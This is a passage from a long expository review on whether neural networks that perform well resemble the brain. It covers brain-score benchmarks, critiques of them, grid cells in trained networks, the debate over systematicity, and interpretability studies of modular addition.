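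Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not predict brain scores. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL scored highest, reaching close to 100 per cent of the ceiling on two of the datasets and 32 per cent on the stories. Schrimpf and colleagues took the results as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

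The ceilings on the two datasets where GPT-2 XL scored near-perfectly were only 0.32 and 0.17, compared with 0.82 in some recordings from IT cortex. Its scores therefore correspond to about 10 and 3 per cent of the total variation. Some of the rest may be language processing that noise hides when a sentence is read only once. The correlation of 0.44 means that skill at next-word prediction accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in brain scores between models.

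Another result counts somewhat against the idea that capability makes a network brain-like. Before training, when its weights were random, GPT-2 XL averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling, only about a fifth below its trained score. Schrimpf and colleagues attributed the untrained score to the network's design.

### Vision networks past 70 per cent accuracy

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested whether the link found in 2014 still held by comparing 135 image networks with recordings from IT cortex in two monkeys. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to predict the neurons' activity less well. Extra training data, transformer designs and training without labels made no difference. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, although at many different positions, so these recordings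 alone would be weak evidence for a general claim. But the team found the same trend in three larger IT datasets on Brain-Score.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that networks on the Brain-Score benchmark predicted neural responses better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, where the best networks explained about half of the neural variation. Above that accuracy, their predictions got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet pictures more accurately than people do, predicted responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex no better than the 2019 network MobileNetV3.

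They attribute the reversal to a change in which parts of a picture the networks rely on. Players of an online game had marked the parts that helped them recognise the object. The overlap between those parts and the ones the networks relied on also peaked and then dropped steeply, as more accurate networks made more use of backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

The researchers tested this explanation in the 2023 study by retraining six existing designs with a penalty for relying on different parts of the picture than people do. The retrained networks predicted IT responses significantly better than the best of the others, which makes the explanation plausible. So a network can be both highly accurate and good at predicting brain responses, and the design of the networks was not the main obstacle.

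The falling line also describes only the best predictors at each level of accuracy, so it doesn't show that every improvement makes a network less like the brain. The last few points on ImageNet may depend on quirks of that dataset, whose labels sometimes name only one of several objects in a picture. A different kind of visual progress might have a different effect. But the results do show that a higher recognition score is not, by itself, a sign of a closer match to visual cortex.

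### Language models that outgrow the match

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Pythia language models at 34 points during their training. Schrimpf was one of the senior authors, so this was not an outsider's critique. The models range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and were all trained on the same text. The team compared the brain with the units in each model that responded more to sentences than to lists of non-words, the same contrast neuroscientists use to locate the language areas in a person.

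Brain predictivity, or how well the models' activity predicted brain recordings, rose sharply and levelled off after about 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens (words or word fragments). The models kept improving at next-word prediction for the rest of training, but this improvement was related to brain predictivity only for about the first 2 billion tokens. How hard each word was for the models to predict also stopped corresponding to how long people took to read it.

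AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the models' ability to predict brain activity closely tracked their grasp of grammar. It was less closely related to their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving long after the brain scores had levelled off. This fits what neurologists know, since people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can lose language and still reason and do mathematics. A good match between a model and these areas would therefore provide little evidence about general intelligence, even if it reflected a shared mechanism.

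*Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied RSA to 23 language models and found that bigger models with more training data were more similar to the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict similarity once they compared the same number of units in each model. Their result is more convincing because the Pythia models they used differ in little besides size, while the 23 models come from many developers and differ in many other ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the measures by feeding the models random strings of tokens. RSA separated these from real sentences less clearly than regression did, and a related measure, CKA, gave random strings and real sentences similar scores.

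Outside language, too, more capable networks have not always predicted brain activity better. In a 2025 competition called Mouse vs. AI, teams built networks to find their way through a virtual environment and compared them with recordings from mouse visual cortex. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes two winning entries. The small network that performed best at the task, with a score of 95.4 per cent, ranked 13th at matching the recordings. The network that matched them best was nearly 13 times as large. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compared networks trained on EEG, electrical recordings from the scalp, with vision and language models. Many pairs were more alike than chance would predict, but larger EEG models were no more similar to the vision and language models than smaller ones were. The stimuli all came from a single television series, which may have limited what the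 comparison could detect.

### What a network may be predicting

Even when a score is high, researchers need to know which properties of the input produced it, as Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Photographs of faces differ from photographs of cars in shape, texture, colour and background. If a network uses texture and a brain uses shape, the network may still predict the brain's activity, because texture and shape are correlated in ordinary photographs. Treating that prediction as proof that both use the same method would again be affirming the consequent. Bowers and colleagues wanted experiments that change one property at a time, and argued that networks had explained very few of the findings psychologists had obtained that way.

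Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, had already used more controlled stimuli. They scanned people viewing real and artificial objects and used RSA to compare the brain responses with activity in 14 convolutional networks. Some of the networks fully captured the early stages of the brain's response to real objects, but none fully captured the later stages. For artificial objects, none fully captured either. Since the brain processes both kinds of object with the same circuits, a network that worked the same way should have matched the early stages no worse for the unfamiliar artificial objects than for the real ones.

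*Monkey See, Model Knew*, by Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, found that language models, which process only text, can predict how the visual cortex of both humans and monkeys responds to pictures. Since monkeys have no language, a simpler explanation is that a description of a scene and a visual response to it both carry information about what is in the scene. Some researchers had taken the predictions of human responses as a sign that human vision is organised around language.

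### A model of nothing but time

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) made a more specific criticism of the language results in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study, concentrating on the passages people had read in a scanner. Recordings made a few seconds apart tend to be similar, whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had divided the sentences between the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. A regression could therefore predict the recordings well by identifying which passage a sentence came from.

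To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no information about language. It represented each sentence with numbers that were similar to those for nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those for sentences in other passages. With the random division, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did. It also accounted for 82 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other. A high score under those conditions had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a model with no information about language could get such a score just as easily.

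Keeping whole passages out of the training set nearly reversed the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers. The middle layers, which had been the worst, now predicted the recordings best. Two facts about each sentence, its length and its place in the passage, explained the surprising success of untrained models. They predicted the recordings better than any combination that included the untrained network. For the trained network, those two facts plus a fixed set of numbers for each word accounted for most of the score. The meaning of a word in context and the structure of the sentence added only a little.

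In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi, Song and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to more models, methods and recordings. They again found that position and word rate did about as well as trained models and fully explained the scores of untrained ones. They also said that many studies avoid these mistakes. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) said the faulty division of the data was a problem for a particular thread of papers. The critics have undermined some influential results, including the near-perfect score for reading passages, but they have not shown that all matches between language models and brains are spurious.

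### Replies from the benchmarkers

Schrimpf and colleagues have acknowledged a mistake in how they supplied the surrounding paragraphs to the models, and report on their code page that correcting it hardly changes the scores. This doesn't address Feghhi and colleagues' main complaint, which was about how the data were divided.

AlKhamissi and colleagues addressed this more directly in their 2025 study of Pythia models by keeping entire topics out of the training set. This halved the raw scores of trained models. Untrained models still predicted brain recordings about half as well as trained ones, which the team attributed to the way their design combines words over time. The critics' explanation could still apply, since sentences in a new topic also vary in length and position. Untrained models in the study also did better when their design marked each word's position in a particular way,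 which is roughly what the critics would expect.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that correlations between language models and brain scans persist with fewer dimensions and with a different similarity measure. The correlations are therefore unlikely to be a statistical accident of comparing very long lists of numbers, but this result doesn't show which properties of the sentences produce them.

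Defenders also have a general answer to Bowers. Schrimpf and colleagues wrote in 2021 that any single model is surely wrong, and that the evidence comes from trends across many models and datasets. If models that are better at one ability have higher brain scores, and other abilities show no such link, that ability probably matters to the brain. This is a reasonable way to use imperfect models, but the trend they relied on most has faded in larger and better-trained models.

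*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that changed brain predictivity on purpose. Language models trained to predict brain activity badly did worse across a range of language tests than comparison models that had kept their predictivity. Models trained to predict brain activity better outperformed the comparison models in every setting. This is evidence that brain predictivity and language ability are connected inside the models, not merely correlated. But the result could occur even if the models and the brain use different algorithms. Brain activity during reading carries information about words and grammar, which any language model needs, and training a model to stop predicting that activity probably removes some of this information.

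### Unlike designs with the same score

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 image networks with high-resolution scans of the human brain, one of the largest comparisons of this kind. They matched the networks to vary one property at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, as did networks trained for quite different tasks. Many of these networks represented pictures in clearly different ways, so Conwell and colleagues suspected that the usual methods of linking networks to brains were too flexible.

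The tie may instead reflect convergence, which Yamins and Nayebi expect on hard tasks. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found some support for this. They broke down the activity of diverse image networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and looked for those that recurred across networks. These shared dimensions also matched the human brain best. Fewer than ten of them per network preserved most of its similarity to the brain.

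This is good evidence of convergence, but only in a small part of what each network does. Conwell and colleagues can also be right, because a method that scores networks mostly on what they share will not reveal how they differ.

A stricter test separates some of the tied networks. Each region of visual cortex resembles some other regions more than others, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reasons that a network layer that truly matched a region should show the same profile of resemblances. These profiles were very stable from one person to another, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks with equivalent scores on a single region differed sharply on this test. The paper also found that networks had reached the limit of the benchmark under regression but not under RSA. It recommends separating the goal of predicting responses in visual cortex from the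 goal of modeling how the cortex computes them, since a network can be useful for the first without achieving the second.

### What a high score supports at each level

A high score gives modest support for similarity at Marr's computational level, which concerns the goal of a computation. It suggests that the network's task requires some of the same information as the brain's. It doesn't identify the brain's goal, since networks trained for different tasks can score alike. For example, *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) proposes that language models fit brain data because learning to predict words yields features that are useful for many purposes, so the brain needn't be a predictor. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), language models predicted the brain activity of people listening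 to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If prediction were the main reason for the match, how surprising the words were should have reproduced the pattern of scores across the models' layers, but it did not.

The algorithmic level covers both representations and the steps that transform them, and the scores are mainly evidence about representations. If a network predicts brain recordings well on inputs kept properly separate from those used to fit the prediction, even after allowing for simple features such as sentence length, then some of what the brain represents can be read out of the network with a weighted sum. That is a real similarity, though some similarity is to be expected. The usual scores provide little evidence about the steps. They barely distinguish a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring parts of a picture layer by layer, from a transformer, which can relate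 distant parts at once.

A high score is almost no evidence that the network and the brain are alike at the implementational level. Each point in a brain scan averages over a very large number of neurons. Even when an electrode records from just a few neurons, the prediction for each site combines the activity of many network units.

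## Training experiments that vary the set-up

Many brain comparisons use ready-made networks, which differ from each other in several ways at once. A researcher who trains her own can choose a task and a feature of the brain, then vary the network design or the training. She keeps the networks that master the task and counts how many have the feature. If nearly all do, whatever the settings, success at the task is good evidence that another network has the feature too. If only a few do, success is weak evidence of the feature, but she can find out what produces it by checking which settings led to networks that have it.

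The share of networks that have the feature depends on which networks the researcher decides to train. Suppose she uses five kinds of training target, all equally easy to learn, and the feature appears in 80 per cent of the networks trained on one kind and in none of the others. If she trains equal numbers on each kind, 16 per cent of her networks have the feature, but if she trains half of them on the kind that produces the feature, 40 per cent do. The breakdown by target is the same in both cases, so it is a better guide than the total.

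### Why grid cells suit path integration

In the dark, people and animals can keep rough track of where they are by adding up their own movements, an ability called *path integration*. Two kinds of brain cell seem to be important for this, and both fire according to the animal's position. A *place cell*, in the hippocampus, fires in one or a few spots. A *grid cell*, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires in many spots that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. A rat has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

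Suppose a corridor has 60 positions. If the brain uses one place cell for each position, it needs 60 cells. It could instead use three modules, whose cells fire at every third, every fourth and every fifth position. That takes 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells, and each of the 60 positions still activates a different combination. The code is also easy to update, because a step to the right shifts the activity in each module by one cell, wherever the animal is. Cells that fired at irregular spots could also give each position its own combination, but the brain would have to learn a separate update for every position.

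*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to connect grid cells to path integration. It also cites an experiment in which mice got worse at path integration after researchers disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact.

In 2018 two teams reported that artificial networks develop similar cells. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to work out their position from their velocity (path integration), and found units that fired in lattices, though often square ones. Andrea Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) reported that path-integrating networks develop hexagonal grids if their units, like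 real neurons, cannot have negative activity. If path integration alone had this effect, it would be an unusually clear case of convergence, and anyone who saw a network track its position could infer how its units fired.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the network design, training method, random starting weights and several other settings, but concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before, which favoured the original claim. They also counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold on a standard measure of hexagonal firing. Most of the networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, but few had any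 such unit.

The networks that developed grids shared a particular kind of training target. Networks trained to report their position as a pair of coordinates developed no grids, and neither did networks trained to reproduce the activity of imitation place cells that each responded most at one spot and less with distance from it. Grids appeared only when the programmers also surrounded each imitation cell's preferred spot with a ring of suppression, which real place cells do not show, and only with certain versions of the ring.

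The ring matters because it gives the targets a preferred wavelength. Along a single line, the strength of a wave of frequency *k* in the cell's response is proportional to

$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E\,\sigma_E\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\,\sigma_I\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

Here $\alpha_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the height and width of the central bump, and $\alpha_I$ and $\sigma_I$ are the depth and width of the suppression. Without suppression, the strength is greatest at *k* = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity across the floor. With a bump of height 1 and width 1 and a suppression of depth 0.25 and width 2, the strength rises from 0.50 at *k* = 0 to a peak of about 0.60 at *k* = 0.68, which corresponds to a wave that repeats every 9.2 units. Training tends to amplify the strongest wave in the targets, and waves running in several directions add up to a lattice.

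Doubling both widths in the formula doubles the spacing of the lattice. The spacing in the experiments also followed the width the programmer had chosen, so a network whose spacing matched a rat's would not have predicted that spacing. Nearly every network also developed only one module.

The wavelength theory, proposed by Sorscher's group, was incomplete. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with settings under which the theory predicted grids. Only one formed grids as well as networks trained on the most favourable target, and two others, identical except for their random starting point, did not. When the team gave the simulated place cells a variety of sizes and several preferred locations each, as real place cells have, the networks tracked their position just as accurately but formed no grids.

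None of this could be seen from how well the networks predict brain activity. Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks of this kind predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks score well because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives a regression more signals to combine when fitting the recordings. They found that networks with more varied activity scored higher, but caution that this correlation is not yet strong evidence.

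Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like units in a network that does no path integration. It estimated its position from single pictures, with no memory and no information about its own movement. Their standard for calling a unit grid-like may have been too loose. They followed Banino's methods, and Sorscher's group has argued that the patterns in Banino's network are hard to distinguish from smoothed noise. Path integration is a poor sign that a network has grid-like units, and if this result holds, the reverse is also true.

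### The replies, and a more favourable reading

Sorscher's group defended its work in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, co-written with Nayebi and Daniel Yamins, who later wrote the convergence theorems. The paper disputed the critics' main analysis and simulations. Schaeffer and colleagues reran one contested set of simulations with 4,096 units per network instead of 1,024, and reported that their finding returned. They also thought the exchange supported them, because all the versions had learned to path-integrate and should all have had grids if the task were enough to produce them.

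Dorrell and Whittington accept that grids depend on the settings but do not consider this fatal, because the brain could use the right settings. This is a fair point. The 11,000 networks show that learning to path-integrate does not generally produce grid cells, but they do not show whether a brain that path-integrates under its own constraints would have to develop them. Dorrell and Whittington see the unrealistic place cells as a more serious problem and have a different explanation.

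They searched for the best code for position with non-negative firing rates, varying how they scored the code and whether it had to support path integration. A *linear* score keeps rewarding a code for further separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. A *nonlinear* score stops doing so once two positions are distinct enough, so it favours codes that separate positions still easily confused. When neurons are scarce, the best codes are as follows.

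| Scoring | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells that each fire in several irregular spots | Several modules of grid cells |

With more neurons than positions, place cells are best in all four cases. On this account, grid cells result from path integration combined with a shortage of neurons, and forming several modules of them also requires a nonlinear score. A network without that shortage could learn the task without the same pressure to form grid cells.

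Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution without being built in. One is their own, so they are not neutral. In the other, Schaeffer and colleagues obtained several modules after adding further requirements to the training. The two sides therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both hold that path integration helps to explain grid cells, but only together with other constraints.

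According to the review, no model of this kind reproduces everything known about grid cells. Some cells in rats respond both to a grid of positions and to the direction the animal is facing, and these cells appear to shift the activity within a module as the animal moves. Standard recurrent networks that develop grids seem to track position differently. They use units that fire in parallel bands, and they can path-integrate without their grid units. So even a network with convincing grid cells may use a different algorithm from a rat's.

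Some features of the brain's code may follow from the task more reliably than hexagonal firing does. Within a module, the activity repeats whenever the animal moves one lattice spacing in either of two directions. Joining all the positions that produce the same activity turns the floor into the surface of a doughnut, or *torus*, and the activity recorded from real grid cells has this shape. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, show that path integration requires a torus under certain assumptions, such as limited firing rates. But when they built a torus into a simulated network and varied its size, hexagonal firing appeared only at intermediate sizes.

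Schaeffer and colleagues had expected something like this. They reasoned that any network that finds ripe apples in photographs will probably represent round red objects somehow, but that it can spread this information over its units in many ways. A capability can therefore be reasonable evidence about the overall shape of a network's activity but poor evidence about its individual units.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument for symbols

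In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought must come from a symbolic system, which builds thoughts out of separate parts, because people have an ability they called *systematicity*. For example, anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A symbolic system that stores the first sentence as *I(a, b, c)*, with a symbol for introducing and one for each person, already has everything it needs for *I(b, c, a)*. A neural network could represent the first sentence as a single pattern, with no separate part for Ann or for introducing, so it might not be able to represent the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks could at best describe how the brain implements a symbolic system.

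Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that this does not mean that no network can behave systematically. They imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of the four would store the language perfectly well. But if every speaker knows exactly these four sentences, the list doesn't explain why nobody knows only three. They also concede that, with extra rules, someone could contrive a symbolic system that allows some arrangements and forbids others. Symbols therefore make systematicity the default but don't guarantee it.

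The argument is best read as probabilistic. The more often networks without built-in symbols turn out to be systematic, the weaker the evidence that human systematicity provides for symbols. Researchers can investigate how often this happens by training such networks.

### The same kind of network, trained differently

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran experiments of this kind in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple instructions that a network has to translate into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one test, the network is trained on many combinations of other verbs, but on "jump" only by itself. It then has to carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice". Standard networks of the time mostly failed, which seemed to support Fodor and Pylyshyn.

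In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) returned to the problem with a transformer, the design behind most language models. After ordinary training, it made no mistakes on new instructions similar to the ones it had learned from, but got 99.3 per cent of the "jump" instructions wrong. They then used *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at solving new ones. They changed what the words meant from one problem to the next, so the network had to work out the meanings from a few examples. Its error rate on "jump" fell to 0.2 per cent. On two tests with new combinations of familiar words, the error rates fell from 51 and 100 per cent to below 0.1 per cent.

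Lake and Baroni also changed how the network took in the examples, but they used only standard transformer parts and added no symbolic machinery. So the earlier failures on these tests did not show that such a network was incapable of combining words, and the later success did not show that it had a symbolic design. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the wider literature, in which meta-learning helped make networks systematic but new designs alone did not.

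The 2023 study also compared a network with people. Twenty-five participants learned a made-up language from 14 examples and then interpreted ten new phrases. Some words stood for coloured circles, and in one version "dax" meant red and "lug" meant blue. Other words were instructions, such as "fep", which meant repeating the preceding circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, then red. The network had practised on 100,000 problems, each with its own set of rules, and its weights did not change during the test.

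| Percentage | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors on "kiki" phrases that kept the original word order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

The network was about as accurate as people and made the same kinds of error, though not in the same proportions. But Lake and Baroni had trained it to make these errors. They used mistakes of the kinds people make as the target answers to some practice questions, at about the rate people made them. As with Centaur, a match that comes from training is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

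In another comparison, which bears more directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn, Lake and Baroni calculated how probable several models made the participants' answers, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. The network scored −358.1, and a symbolic program that was given the rules and sometimes made human-like errors scored −357.2, which is a tie by the study's own standard. We cannot determine from these answers whether people use symbols, because a program with symbols and a network without built-in ones predict them equally well. The network did clearly better when people had to guess the meanings of words without any examples, but it had been trained on other participants' guesses, and the symbolic program could not be adjusted to fit them.

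### Where the trained network breaks down

Lake and Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but they also reported that the network got everything wrong on SCAN instructions that required longer answers than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who had argued against Fodor and Pylyshyn in the 1980s, told Live Science that nobody had previously succeeded in training a network to be fully compositional, but that this one could not generalise to new types of sentence. The network that learned the made-up language matched humans on that task but had almost no general ability. Its vocabulary was limited to eight words and six colours, and it had no way to add to them.

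Goodale and Mascarenhas found failures much closer to the original task. They tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers and described as perfectly systematic. They generated 100 new phrases in the language of the human experiment and gave the network each one with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25. On one phrase they examined closely, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the word it had to use in a new way meant green, but only 16 per cent when that word meant yellow.

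The network's training problems included rules for repeating something two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat something once or nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new version without any rules that produced four repetitions. It could not reliably learn "four times", even though its training problems included three and five repetitions. By contrast, the sine-wave network described earlier could fill in values between its training examples.

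Nobody has tested people on these new phrases, and people also made mistakes on the original ones, so the comparison is incomplete. But it is hard to believe that an adult who understood "three times" and "five times" could not learn "four times". Goodale and Mascarenhas are right that the network is not systematic in the way people appear to be. They also object that even perfect behaviour would not explain why every human mind is systematic. This is less convincing, because if everyone's early experience gives them the right practice, that might explain it.

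Other researchers disagree about how far meta-learning can go. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that networks succeed at such tasks, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, however, reports that after meta-learning, a network could combine rules about colours and animals in ways its examples had not shown. Like people, it did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed up. This is a similarity in how the network learns within a task, which accuracy alone would not show.

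Lake and Baroni suggest that children might become systematic through more ordinary practice than training on thousands of artificial languages, since children get better at learning words as they grow up and need years of schooling to master mathematics and logic. Despite its training on a great deal of language, GPT-4 got only 58 per cent on their task in 2023. If people become systematic through practice, children who have had less varied practice should sometimes understand one arrangement of familiar words and not another. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, such children should be very hard to find.

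## Studies of how a network does one task

The answers people gave in Lake and Baroni's experiment could not settle whether they used symbols, but researchers can study more than a network's answers. They can record every number the network computes, change any of them and run it again. This way, they have recovered parts of the algorithms behind a few narrow capabilities, most completely for addition and more tentatively for chess.

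### Reading activity and changing it

In *probing*, researchers try to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. For example, they might run a language model on many questions about dates, record the activity at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of the units' activity that gives the month in the question. If the same sum works for new questions, the layer contains information about the month. Keller and Eisenmann point out that neuroscientists decode brain scans in essentially the same way.

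The network may still not use what the probe finds. Someone with a good ear might tell which key a typist pressed from the sound of the typewriter, but muffling the typewriter wouldn't change the letter it prints.

*Activation patching* tests whether specific activity inside a network affects its answer. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Because she changes nothing else, any difference in the answer is an effect of the copied activity.

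Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used both methods on the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They asked it questions such as "What is six months after August?". Earlier probing had found that the model represents the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock. When the team copied activity from the sum "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. It apparently answered the August question by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then turning 14 into a month, rather than by moving six places round the circle.

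Patching in the other direction supported this. Activity from questions about months made the model give the predicted total for an ordinary sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. The model did contain the circle, but did not use it to add.

Patching tests only the activity that the researcher thought to copy, and mixing two runs can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. In a related test, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the signal tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that the signal alone may not fully control them.

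### Adding on a clock face

In *modular addition*, numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do modular addition with a limit of 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

The networks learned to place each number on a circle and add the angles. They did this by multiplying and adding coordinates, using two identities from school trigonometry:

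$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

Take 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The 8 is at 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The 6 is at 180 degrees, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities give

$$\cos(x+y) = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$$
$$\sin(x+y) = (-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$$

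which is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The network then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point it has computed. The right hour scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. With 113 numbers round the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The networks therefore use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a second clock face, where each hour is 150 degrees from the last, the right answer's neighbours score −0.87. When the scores from both faces are added, the right answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.

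Nanda and colleagues found five important circles in the network they studied most closely. They confirmed this by *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network's activity. The network did no better than chance when they disabled the five circles, but did slightly better than before when they disabled all the others.

The network soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues measured the circular mechanism separately and found that it had been growing gradually before the climb, which came as training removed the memorised answers. A sudden gain in performance therefore need not mean a sudden change inside the network. Yudkowsky treated the size of the jump between one Go program and the next as important. That is a different case, but there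 too a jump in results does not by itself show that the mechanism is new.

### A different algorithm with the same score

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this algorithm the clock and discovered another, the pizza, that is just as accurate. The pizza algorithm also places the two numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. The table shows where this point falls for several pairs of hours that add up to 2.

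| Sum | Direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 o'clock | 1.00 |
| 12 + 2 | 1 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 7 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 7 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0.00 |

All the points lie on one line through the centre, from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Each of the other answers has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line nearest the point, as though the circle were a sliced pizza. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. The network makes up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

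Which algorithm a network learned depended on its *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. Attention makes it easy to multiply two inputs, which the clock requires. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it was always equal, the network learned the pizza, which needs only absolute values. As they gradually restored normal attention, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Both kinds got every test answer right, so nobody could tell from the scores which algorithm a network had learned.

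Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues did not fully analyse. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes the circle as a robust regularity and lists seven studies that found it. Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for a circle may partly explain the difference.

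McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can break a sum into smaller ones. For example, to add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, one can add their remainders after division by 3, then do the same for division by 4. Both sums are 2, and the only hour from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2. McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar but approximate. Each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set.

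These networks therefore converged only partly, since nearly all of them combine several repeating patterns but do so by different steps. Such patterns also appear outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures came to use repeating patterns and trigonometric identities.

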